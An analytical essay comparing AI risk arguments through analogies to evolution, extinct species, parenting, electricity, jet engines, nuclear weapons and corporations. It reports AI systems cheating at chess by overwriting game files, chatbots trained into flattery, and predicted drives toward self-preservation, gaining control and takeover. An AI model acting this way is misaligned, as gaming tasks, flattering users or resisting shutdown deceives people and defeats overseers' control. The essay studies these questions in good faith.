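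Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution. Natural selection corresponds to gradient descent, passing on genes to a good score in training, and human desires to whatever the AI ends up wanting. Selection favoured our ancestors only for passing on their genes, yet it produced people who want sex, sweet food and friendship for their own sake, and who use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI trained to do what people want will probably end up wanting something else that was only correlated with a good score during training.

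*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, explains the mechanism with squirrels. A squirrel could store nuts because it wants descendants and has worked out that it must survive the winter to have them. That would take a brain that understands winter, food, mating and how they connect, and squirrels had to get through winters long before they could have evolved one. Random mutation could much more easily produce an urge to bury nuts. The human taste for sugar arose in the same way, as a proxy, or stand-in, for nutrition, and it worked until people learned to make sweets. The mismatch between a proxy and the original target can stay hidden until a creature is clever enough to transform its surroundings, so an AI's good behaviour during training would offer little reassurance.

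The book's best evidence comes from AI rather than squirrels. Companies trained chatbots partly on users' approval, and the chatbots acquired something like an urge to flatter, which persisted even when a user was losing touch with reality. The training data were equally consistent with helping people and with winning their approval. But people noticed the flattery, and companies could train against it. The book's conclusion requires a flaw that people fail to notice or fix before the AI is too powerful to stop, and it is hard to judge how likely that is from squirrels or flattering chatbots.

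Other people draw the opposite lesson from the same history. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* judges humans by how many copies of their genes exist. There are more than eight billion people, while no other species of great ape numbers more than a few hundred thousand, so by that measure humans are well aligned with what evolution selected for. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* objects instead that selection favoured particular traits, which changed with conditions, rather than fitness in general. Someone who trains an AI to classify pictures keeps the same criterion throughout, so the AI should be much more likely to do what its trainers selected for.

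In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this dispute, the comparison's defender replies that such differences don't change the lesson. The defender argues that humans aren't motivated by genetic fitness, and that whatever a powerful agent doesn't explicitly value will get lost as its options grow. Parental love already does less to spread genes than it once did, because people have found other ways to look after their families. The two sides seem to disagree partly about when to judge whether selection succeeded. Humans look like a success if judged by today's population, but birth rates in most rich countries are below replacement level.

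### Whether a lifetime is the closer match

The most detailed objection comes from Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in machine learning. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) responds to Soares's prediction that an AI's abilities will at some point leap ahead and the methods that had kept it aligned will stop working. People who expect this "sharp left turn" often point to humans, whose abilities grew enormously in a very short time by evolutionary standards.

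Pope thinks the rapid growth in human capabilities had a cause that AI development lacks. Genes set up a brain that learns for a lifetime, but in most species nearly everything it learns is lost at death. He assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, so each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each update of the genes. Humans began to keep some of that learning once they could pass knowledge on through culture. Even if only a ten-thousandth of it survived from one generation to the next, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers have no similar store of lost learning to recover, because they put most of their computing power into one large model instead of training billions of short-lived learners and then deleting them.

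Pope also objects to the contraception example because it treats ancient and modern people as a single system that was trained in the ancestral environment and then misbehaved when deployed in the modern world. He argues that people alive today learned only from modern experience, so ancient and modern people are separate training runs on different data. He concludes that AI training is more like learning within one lifetime, in which a brain adjusts its connections in response to rewards and failed predictions.

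Quintin Pope compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because its owners, who are insane space clowns, fit landmines as hubcaps, and he argues that other carmakers can learn almost nothing from it. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that this standard would rule out almost every reference class argument, since people could dismiss any past case once they understood its mechanism and found that it didn't directly apply to AI. He added that a successful company selling cars with landmines on them would be rather useful evidence about how far to trust carmakers.

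Pope's reply to Mowshowitz puts the dispute in terms of probability. Let L be the leap in human abilities, and let G be the hypothesis that some general feature of optimisation causes such leaps. As Pope reads him, Soares believes that

P(L | G) ≈ 1 and P(L | not G) ≈ 0

which would make the human leap very strong evidence for G. Pope thinks that evolution's peculiar two-level structure would have caused the leap anyway, so that

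P(L | not G) ≈ 1

and the leap is no evidence at all. There is plenty of room between these positions. Someone who starts at 20% for G, and thinks the leap had an even chance of happening without it, should move to about 33%.

Mowshowitz also asked why Pope's account should reassure anyone, since it makes values depend on details of the training data and conditions that companies change with every new model. Pope found this baffling because he couldn't see where else an AI's values would come from. Each seems right on his own point. Pope has weakened evolution as evidence of danger, but that doesn't show that AI is safe.

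In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection by comparing natural selection to the people who develop AI. They argue that developers also keep whatever works without knowing how it works, and that any method of "growing" a mind this way is likely to go wrong somehow. Pope had already heard this argument in conversation and rejected it. He holds that programmers choose their methods for reasons that have nothing in common with the causes at work in evolution, so evolution offers no lesson about their choices. Only the general worry that people don't understand what they are making remains, and it doesn't depend on a comparison with evolution.

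Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, gave a more specific answer in the comments on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He argued that mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without any outside data. The language models of 2023 couldn't improve themselves like that, so a human-style leap might still lie ahead. Pope replied that such learning works only where the learner can tell its good outputs from its bad ones, which is easy in chess or formal proofs but much harder for scientific theories or military strategies. Developers have since trained language models heavily on problems with checkable answers, which fits both Pope's account of where self-improvement works and Byrnes's expectation that it was coming. Pope accepts that AI could advance very fast once it contributes to AI research,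 and denies only that evolution is a reason to expect this.

The two sides differ widely in their estimates as well as their comparisons. Pope and a co-author, Nora Belrose, later put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%, while the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book implies near certainty. The comparisons may have shaped the estimates, but the pattern would look the same if each side had reached its estimate first.

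### What evolution's defenders concede

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think training closely resembles evolution, and in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another supplement to the book, they argue from the differences that AI will lack human kindness. The instructions for a whole person had to fit into about 750 megabytes of DNA, much of it repetitive. That left no room for a complete guide to faking friendship, so genes that produced real friends were a simpler way to produce people who seemed friendly. Gradient descent adjusts every number in the model directly and can store huge numbers of conversational patterns, so there is less pressure toward that shortcut. They add that most evolved animals aren't kind in the human way either, and give the example of lions, which routinely kill other lions' cubs.

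So they rely on the similarity to expect strange goals and on the differences to rule out friendly ones. These positions are consistent, since a blind process could reliably produce surprises even if human friendship in particular depended on the history of one group of apes. But this reasoning makes it hard for any evidence from evolution to count against their view, because they can treat every welcome result as a local accident. They do warn against broad biological comparisons, such as ranking early chatbots with insects or lizards.

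*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* compares AI development to selective breeding instead of natural selection. AI developers choose the training data and what to reward, much as dog breeders controlled their animals' surroundings and chose which ones had puppies. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands, have less of the stress hormone cortisol, and release more of the bonding hormone oxytocin when they see a human face. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and most breeds that do were bred for aggression.

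The essay also warns that a superintelligent dog might love its owners and still replace them with artificial ones that played with it more. Being good company at one level of ability doesn't guarantee good goals at a much higher one, which is the original worry about proxies. The essay ends by recommending that researchers study trained models directly, since no comparison is close enough to replace that work.

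### Gorillas and mammoths

Another biological comparison concerns what happens to a species when a more capable one appears, rather than how AI is trained. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, calls this the gorilla problem. Gorillas share ancestors with humans, and their survival now depends on what humans decide. In a passage from *Human Compatible* (2019) quoted by the NZ Herald, Russell says gorillas have "essentially no future" beyond what people allow them. He compares their position to the one people would be in with more capable AI.

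The gorilla comparison is a precedent for losing control rather than for extinction, since gorillas still exist and some people work hard to protect them. A forecaster who thinks the comparison is perfect could therefore give a high probability of existential catastrophe, if that includes a permanent loss of power, but a much lower probability that everyone dies.

The obvious difference is that gorillas didn't design humans, so they couldn't test early humans, choose what they learned or refuse to make more of them. Russell himself uses this difference in his book, which proposes building machines that remain unsure what people want and so have a reason to let people correct them.

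The disappearance of mammoths and other large animals after humans spread across the world looks like a worse precedent, but scientists still dispute what caused it. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025) reviews 360 papers, of which 82 attribute the extinctions mainly to humans, 82 mainly to climate, and 71 to a combination of the two. Most of the others propose no main cause. The evidence that humans were responsible is stronger in some places than others, and almost all the studies of islands attribute the extinctions to them. Counting papers doesn't settle who is right, but anyone who cites mammoths as victims of a cleverer species is taking a side in an unresolved debate.

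If humans caused the extinctions, how they did so still matters for the comparison with AI. The review lists several mechanisms. People hunted large animals, sometimes taking the young of slow-breeding species, and collected the eggs of giant birds. They also burned and cleared habitats, and their livestock competed with wild animals for food. These mechanisms involve different mixtures of intent, indifference and competition.

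Hunters meant to kill individual animals, but they could have wiped out a species without meaning to or even noticing. If a herd would grow by 2% a year without hunting and hunters take 3%, it shrinks by about 1% a year, halving in roughly 70 years and falling to a thousandth of its original size in about 700. No single generation of hunters would see much change. AI has no obvious need to hunt people, so this part of the comparison seems weak.

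Indifference carries over to AI more easily. A speaker recorded by Big Think says that humans never conspired against gorillas but "don't care about them enough". Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect human extinction to be a side effect of an AI pursuing something else. On this reading, the important questions are whether AI would care about people at least a little and whether people could defend the things they need. Unlike mammoths, which couldn't organise a defence, people can see the danger coming, but that helps only if they act while they are still more capable than AI.

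Humans have also exterminated animals on purpose. The Tasmanian government paid bounties for thylacines, striped marsupial predators, because farmers blamed them for killing sheep. An analogous AI would see people as a threat, perhaps because they might switch it off or build a rival. This scenario is more specific than one in which the AI is indifferent to people, and it requires an AI that wants to protect itself.

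The review also found that explanations of the extinctions vary by scientific field. In ecology journals, 36% of papers favour human causes and 17% favour climate. In Quaternary science, which studies the most recent ice ages, the figures are 15% and 31%. In archaeology, 58% of papers propose no main cause. These differences needn't reflect prejudice, since the fields work with different evidence. Still, an ecologist and an archaeologist who both thought of mammoths when asked about AI might have quite different accounts of the extinction in mind. A person's background could therefore affect a forecast even if it didn't affect which comparison they chose.

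### Whether designed systems share evolved drives

Humans and gorillas both come from a long line of animals that competed to survive. AI does not, so some researchers think the species comparison fails. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate, which evolved in certain social animals, and that a machine could be intelligent without having that wish.

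Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has argued that AI will undergo natural selection. In his view, companies and users will keep copying the systems that compete best, and over time these will acquire drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but they argue that selection comes in degrees. *The Selfish Machine* gives computer viruses as a marginal case, because the most infectious ones spread but often don't mutate. Boudry and Friederich think AI development is closer to domestication, since people with foresight choose which systems to copy, and customers may well prefer obedient ones.

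They agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "went feral" and copied themselves without human supervision, selection would favour whatever helped them spread, which could be very dangerous. The disagreement is therefore about whether people will stay in charge of the copying. Someone who already expects people to lose control will find the species comparison apt, while others will prefer the comparison with dogs. Neither side can then use its comparison as independent evidence on that question.

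Hinton thinks AI could acquire such drives without evolving. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that smart AI agents will quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, because both help with almost any other goal (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). In a somewhat similar way, a chess program has no fear of death but protects its king because it needs the king to win.

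Rogelberg supports Hinton's view with an experiment in which AI systems cheated at chess by overwriting the game's files or getting another chess program to choose their moves. The experiment is evidence that AI will pursue a goal by means its makers didn't want, but not that it tries to stay alive. The argument about subgoals also doesn't establish how strong those subgoals would be. An AI with a narrow task and a short deadline has less reason to seek power than one planning for the next century.

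### Parents, children and descendants

In April 2025 Hinton compared AI to a "cute tiger cub" and said people should worry unless they could be very sure it wouldn't want to kill them when it grew up. A cub has a tiger's dispositions, and its keeper's affection won't remove them. By August he was recommending the relationship between a mother and her baby as a model instead. He told the Las Vegas audience that a baby controlling its mother is the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He therefore wants AI companies to build in "maternal instincts", with AI as the mother and humanity as the baby.

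A baby can get its mother to respond by crying because she cares about it, even though it has no authority over her and couldn't win a fight with her. Hinton hopes that AI would care about people in this way and would want to go on caring. He argues that most mothers would refuse to delete their maternal instinct if they could, because they don't want their babies to die.

The main difficulty is getting the maternal instinct into the machine, which Hinton has said he doesn't know how to do. Evolution favored mothers who care because a baby carries half its mother's genes, but AI shares no genes with people. Yudkowsky and Soares's point about friendship also applies, since training an AI to act like a devoted mother might produce only a good imitation of one. Even real maternal care isn't entirely reassuring as a model for humanity's future, because the mother makes nearly all the decisions.

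The argument about parental love in *The Standard Analogy* looks different from the baby's point of view. Modern parents may have fewer children than would best spread their genes, but they often look after the ones they have extremely well, so a failure by natural selection's standard can be good for the child. Applying the case to AI therefore requires deciding whether humanity is in the position of evolution or of the baby.

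Hinton's estimate doesn't seem to have changed much when he changed comparisons. Rogelberg reports that in June 2025, after Hinton had compared AI to a tiger cub but before he compared it to a mother, he put the chance of AI wiping out humans at 10% to 20%. He had given the same range in 2024 after allowing for other people's views. This is only weak evidence against the idea that comparisons affect forecasts, because Hinton uses the tiger cub to illustrate the danger and the mother to illustrate his proposed remedy.

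Hanson compares humanity to parents and regards AIs as our descendants, following the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called them "mind children" in the 1980s. Every generation gives way to one with somewhat different values, and people from a few thousand years ago would probably dislike much about the present. AIs learn from human writing and will take over roles that humans designed, so Hanson expects them to inherit much from us. He suspects that much of the fear of AI is a fear of change that would apply to our biological descendants too.

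This comparison can change people's estimates of existential risk without changing what they expect to happen. Suppose two people both expect AIs to run the world by 2200, with few humans left but no massacre. One sees this as the end of humanity and counts it as an existential catastrophe, while the other sees it as a succession and doesn't. They could give estimates of 90% and 1% while expecting exactly the same events, and a better base rate wouldn't bring their estimates closer.

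Human culture varies enormously, but nearly all babies are born with capacities for attachment, fear, pain and eventually sympathy, and parents rely on these without having to create them. A language model learns from human culture without being born with these capacities. *Deep Differences* compares it to someone locked in a box who has to predict the conversation of aliens. With enough practice, the person could predict what a drunk alien would say without getting drunk, and could likewise learn what friendly aliens say without becoming friendly.

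The missing dispositions also include some bad ones. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* points out that the human brain often rewards cruelty, cheating and violence, and that parents can't switch this off. AI developers can choose what to reward, so they might in principle get better behaviour from an AI than any parent could get from a child.

But developers don't fully control what a model learns from those rewards. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly across many unrelated subjects. The essay notes that people's characters don't usually change so much in response to recent rewards. A parent who catches a child cheating at cards has little reason to expect the child to become cruel to strangers the next day. This is also a problem for Pope's comparison, because it is a known difference between gradient descent and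 the lifetime learning he thinks it resembles.

The comparison with upbringing can support both hope and worry, even among experienced parents. People who stress what children learn from their culture will expect AI to turn out roughly human, while those who stress what babies are born with will expect something stranger.

Amodei has compared training a model to the development of a child's brain, but in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he casts humanity as the adolescent. He describes AI as a rite of passage that will give people immense power before it is clear that their institutions are mature enough to handle it. On this view, the danger lies partly in human politics and could remain even if every AI did exactly what its makers intended.

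The fact that most teenagers survive adolescence is less encouraging for humanity than it might sound, because teenagers usually have adults around who have been through it and humanity has no equivalent. The matching reference class would be civilisations that have developed powerful technology, and ours is the only one we know of.

### Where people say they found their comparisons

Amodei is unusually open about where he got this comparison. His essay begins with a scene from *Contact*, the film of Carl Sagan's novel, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. He says his mind keeps returning to that scene when he thinks about AI. His self-report supports only a broad version of the selection link, in which a person's background includes what they have watched and read, because he credits a film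 and not his work or family.

In the remarks that Rogelberg quotes, Hinton gives a different kind of reason. He says mother and baby are "the only model we have" of the kind of control he is looking for, and he doesn't mention raising children of his own. So he seems to have started with the problem and searched for a case that fitted it. The rationalisation link also runs from a wanted conclusion to a comparison, but Hinton's conclusion is a proposal for making AI safe, not a risk estimate.

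The best-known users of these comparisons don't fit a simple version of the selection link, in which people draw comparisons from their own profession, as a biologist might from evolution. Yudkowsky is a self-taught AI theorist, Soares used to be a software engineer, and Russell and Hinton are computer scientists. These are only a few famous people, and famous comparisons spread, so many of those who now cite gorillas or contraception may have heard them from someone else who worries about AI. In that case, a forecaster's social circle could influence their choice of comparison more than their professional training does.

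## Comparisons with past technologies, corporations and failed alarms

Things people have made, such as electric motors or companies, are better documented than gorillas and mammoths. Historians know roughly when factories bought motors and how output changed afterwards. Some of the people who compare AI with these things also know them from their own work, so these comparisons are a better place to look for the selection link.

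### Electricity and the speed of adoption

The best-known comparison of AI with past technologies is in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who reject numerical estimates of extinction risk. They class AI with electricity and the internet as a general-purpose technology, one that eventually changes most of the economy. They expect the change to be profound and to take decades.

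Narayanan's talk *AI as Normal Technology*, named after the essay, splits this process into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as the language model. Companies build products from it, such as a code editor. Individuals try the products. Finally, organisations, laws and habits adapt. The three stages after invention each have their own causes of delay. For instance, a model that passes the bar exam isn't yet a useful legal product, because lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.

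Electricity is the standard example of slow adoption. Generating stations were running in New York and London by 1881. Summarising work by the economic historian Paul David in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, Buteau reports that in 1899 only 3% of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery. The motors' share had reached about 78% by 1929, which was 45 years after a factory first used one. Devine (1983) calls this perhaps the most rapid and complete transition in energy use, yet it took more than a generation.

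Factory owners gained very little when they only replaced the steam engine with an electric one. As History News Network explains, a single steam engine had driven a whole production line through belts, so owners had stacked the floors around it and placed machines to suit the engine. The gains came when owners redesigned their factories on a single floor, around the flow of the work. In the comparison with AI, a new model corresponds to the electric motor, and a company's procedures correspond to the factory's layout. If the comparison holds, companies will need time to change their procedures, so people will have time to notice most problems and respond, even if the models improve very quickly.

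Some readers seem to have taken up the comparison because they had already become less impressed with AI, as in the rationalisation link. Interest in the essay surged after August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, written the next month, Narayanan and Kapoor called this strange, because their argument doesn't depend on model progress slowing down. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and admits that its own author shares that wish.

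The selection link also has some support. Narayanan and Kapoor talked to many people who run AI strategy in various industries, and found that they already thought along similar lines because of what they had seen at work. The evidence is informal, and these people had chosen to discuss the essay with Narayanan and Kapoor, but their experience did come before the comparison.

The two sides disagree about how fast people are adopting AI now, and both argue partly from their own work. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier studied about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that they were looking at the most cautious institutions, but that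 the boldest users will set the pace of adoption. He cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and said that as a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area he found the figure about right. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The surveys asked about different uses, so both figures could be correct.

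Slow adoption is less reassuring if a few fast adopters are enough to cause a catastrophe. Alexander is a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. Its most important adopters are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies already use their newest models and face little regulation, so invention could speed up even if hospitals and law firms adopt AI slowly. The economists Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) class generative AI as both a general-purpose technology, like the dynamo, and a tool for making further inventions, like the microscope. They expect businesses to absorb it slowly, as they did earlier technologies. ThatTheir comparison with general-purpose technologies supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but Alexander is worried about AI's use in making further inventions.

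Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the laboratory, such as the need to learn from real use. They concede in a note in their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

Kapoor and Narayanan don't apply the electricity argument to deliberate misuse. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) concluded that AI's effects on jobs had been normal so far but its dangers were not. Replying in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adapt. They hope defenders will gain at least as much from AI as attackers do. They point out that automated tools have found software flaws at a superhuman rate for years and are now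 used mainly for defence. They also recall a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

### Whether a technology can act on its own

*Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* responds to an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI. It argues that such delegation would make AI nothing like the internet, and that even the Industrial Revolution mostly replaced muscle power and left the thinking to people. A commenter replied that executives might consult many narrow systems without handing the company to any one of them.

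Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep control of AI, and that much future work will consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. But they also describe their view as "as much a prescription as a prediction", so a risk estimate based on it depends partly on whether people follow the prescription. The history of electricity can help estimate how long adoption takes, but not how often people follow advice to keep control of a machine that makes decisions.

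In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with three *AI 2027* authors that AI is broadly a normal technology until it reaches "strong AGI", and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. Their Asterisk article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, defines strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for it, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They still disagree about whether AI will soon stop being a normal technology, which the adoption record of electric motors can't settle.

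The joint statement also predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. That forecast already looks wrong, because AI agents settled famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. In May 2026, in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they renamed after the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan accepted "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help. But they have kept the comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists later essays, including one arguing that AI won't replace software engineers and another arguing that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

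The *AI 2027* team, who disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor, want to make AI arrive more gradually, as electricity did. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that they now recommend an international deal to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. They think governments would have to arrange a slow transition, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the delay to happen anyway.

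### Jet engines and second tries

*Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes LeCun as saying that worrying about aligning superhuman AI today is like worrying about turbojet safety in 1920, and that safety will come through "a process of iterative refinement", as it did for cars and aeroplanes. 21st Century Chronicle reported another version, in which the year is 1930 and LeCun adds that turbojets eventually became "incredibly reliable and safe". In this analogy, human-level AI is the turbojet, and today's alignment researchers are trying to make it safe before anyone has built one.

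The turbojet comparison depends on the year chosen. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a turbojet patent in January 1930 and had an engine running in 1937. LeCun said in 2025 that human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. By that forecast, AI in 2025 was about as far from human level as the turbojet in 1930 was from a running engine. An engineer in 1930 could already have started thinking about what might break, and LeCun has started doing so for AI. He expects future systems to pursue explicit objectives within built-in guardrails.

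The comparison also implies that repeated improvement will work. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, is an example. Two Comets broke up in the air in 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators recovered wreckage from the sea and put another Comet in a water tank, where they raised and lowered the cabin pressure until the metal cracked. Engineers were able to apply the findings to later aircraft because the crashes killed only the people on board.

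Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence won't allow this. In their book they compare it to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch. A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this point. Suppose a technology goes through n serious failures before it becomes safe, and each has a probability f of being one from which humanity can't recover. The chance that the process ends in disaster is

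1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Let f be the chance that any one failure ends the process. For jet engines f is zero, however many crashes there are. For AI, 20 failures would give a total risk of 0.2% if f is 0.01%, and 18% if f is 1%. Two people who agree on how engineers made aviation safe can therefore give estimates of AI risk that differ by a factor of 90.

LeCun replies that the early failures will be small. He agrees with many safety researchers that today's kind of language model is uncontrollable, but thinks such models are too weak to be a threat. Small early failures help if weak systems reveal the flaws that would matter in strong ones. Engineers could find the Comet's weakness in a tank because the metal cracked there as it had in the air. An equivalent test of a weak AI would miss the flaw if the AI behaved well only while it lacked the power to do otherwise.

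LeCun's career fits the comparison. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) describes him as a professor of electrical and computer engineering, among other subjects, who now chairs the AI company AMI Labs. An engineer might well expect safety to come from building things and fixing them. But Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him for work in the same field, are far more worried, so technical background seems to have at most a loose influence on which comparison a forecaster chooses.

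### Nuclear weapons and near misses

People who fear AI often compare it with nuclear weapons. In May 2023 Hinton, Amodei and hundreds of others signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In this comparison, AI companies or countries are like the nuclear powers, and an AI that escapes control is like an accidental launch. The comparison implies a race in which each side takes risks because it fears falling behind, but the history of nuclear weapons also includes treaties, inspections and eight decades of survival.

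The same incidents can support either lesson. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. An optimist can say that a human check worked, while a pessimist can say that the outcome depended on who was on duty that night. The two camps in the joint statement at least agree that current AI should have no autonomous control over nuclear weapons, a policy that fits this incident.

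Getting through 80 years without a nuclear war is weaker evidence about the yearly risk than it seems. If the risk had been 1% a year, the chance of avoiding war for that long would have been about 45% (0.99⁸⁰). At 0.1% a year, it would have been about 92%. The record therefore favours the lower risk by only about two to one, although the chance of a war over a century is about 10% at the lower risk and 63% at the higher one.

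Forecasters disagree about whether the historical record contains a nuclear war. Alexander, in his AI Futures Project essay, mentions a base rate of one nuclear conflict in 80 years, which counts the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. That is 1.25% a year, or about 27% over 25 years. Counting only the years since then gives a base rate of zero. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. In another exchange, two groups of skilled forecasters disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Alexander uses this disagreement against Narayanan and Kapoor, who had treated nuclear war as a risk with a firmer basis than AI catastrophe. He thinks AI is harder to forecast than nuclear war, but only in degree.

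Kapoor and Narayanan think the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons fails on control of materials. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make, and even so, limiting their spread has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. They argue that the main techniques of AI are widely known and that rival states can match the leading models within months. Defenders of the comparison can point to advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Kapoor and Narayanan accept export controls on chips as a modest measure, but expect them to delay rivals by months at most.

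A more basic difference between nuclear weapons and advanced AI makes the precedent less comforting. A warhead has no goals and cannot copy itself or try to escape its silo. Eighty years of surviving nuclear weapons are therefore evidence about how well people restrain themselves and one another, not about how well they would restrain a weapon that can plan.

### Corporations as existing artificial agents

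Two science fiction writers compared AI with companies in December 2017. Ted Chiang, writing for BuzzFeed News, cited Elon Musk's example of an AI built only to pick strawberries that turns the whole world into strawberry fields. Chiang thought this described technology companies better than AI, because they pursue growth whatever the side effects. Charles Stross, speaking at a hackers' conference in Leipzig, called corporations "slow AIs". In this analogy, a company's rules are the program, profit is the goal, and the staff are replaceable parts.

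Both men had worked in the software industry, Chiang as a technical writer and Stross as a programmer, so they had seen companies from the inside, though so have millions of people who never thought of the comparison. Chiang suspected that executives were imagining a machine with their own habits, and Stross was more concerned about what companies would do with the technology. Neither used the comparison mainly to warn about superintelligence, but others argue from it that if people struggle to control organisations made of people, they might do worse with something cleverer. Alexander objected to Chiang's essay in 2018. He said that a danger from companies doesn't make a danger from computers imaginary.

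The history of leaded petrol can make the comparison with corporations either reassuring or alarming. Companies began selling it in 1923, doctors soon warned that it would poison people, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. A reassured observer sees a harmful product that governments eventually removed, while an alarmed one, accepting the same facts, sees companies that poisoned the public for 98 years because it was profitable. Companies' record is reassuring if the question is whether they have wiped out humanity, but much worse if the question is whether they stop when they are doing serious harm.

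How well this record carries over to AI depends partly on speed. A company is limited by how fast its people can think and meet to make decisions, and courts and regulators work at a similar pace. An AI that planned 50 times faster could do a year's planning in about a week. The 98 years of leaded petrol would shrink to two only if everything else sped up as much. It probably wouldn't, because factories and experiments take time, and Narayanan and Kapoor's limits on adoption do apply here.

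AI models also differ from companies' employees in that they can be copied. A company can't duplicate its best engineer, so it has to hire people who are less good or different. Large numbers don't fully make up for this. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote. The owner of an AI model can run thousands of copies of the best version. The copies may also share the same flaw, which could make it easier to find in testing or more damaging if testers miss it.

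For extinction risk, the most important difference between corporations and advanced AI may be that corporations depend on human staff. The East India Company once ruled much of India with an army larger than Britain's own. In 1857 many of its Indian soldiers rebelled, and a year later the British government took over its territories. Employees of ordinary companies can also refuse orders, talk to journalists or leave. Even a ruthless company needs living workers and customers. AI still needs people to build its chips and keep the electricity on, but if machines took over that work, it would no longer have this reason to keep people alive.

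The comparison with companies is most reassuring to someone who expects AI to remain slow, hard to copy and dependent on people. AI is already easy to copy, and forecasters disagree about whether it will remain slow and dependent on people. They can't use Freitas-Groff's 20% figure for control of resources by governments and corporations to work out how much to adjust for these differences between AI and companies.

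*Understanding AI as a social technology* offers a third view besides *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. In this tradition, AI belongs with markets and bureaucracies because all three organise knowledge on a scale no individual could manage, and none needs a mind to do so. A forecaster who sees AI this way can expect great political and cultural upheaval but consider a machine takeover very unlikely.

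### Alarms that came to nothing

Sceptics often group fears of AI with earlier scares. The investor Marc Andreessen, who helped write one of the first popular web browsers, argued in 2023 that fear of AI is a moral panic like those over many earlier inventions. The base rate for this reference class is the share of past warnings that came true, which measures the reliability of alarmed people rather than the danger of machines.

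The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is a favourite example. Many programs stored years as two digits, so computers might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January. Sceptics point out that Italy and other countries that prepared much less also had few problems. But some unrepaired systems did fail. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated women's ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results in a test for Down's syndrome. Most likely, the danger was real but smaller than the worst predictions, and repairs removed an unknown share of it.

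Other alarms are easier to classify as either false or acted on in time. In 1910 some people feared that poisonous gas in the tail of Halley's Comet would kill everyone as the Earth passed through it, but the gas was far too thin to hurt anybody. When chemists warned that certain gases were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed in 1987 to restrict them, which prevented the worst damage.

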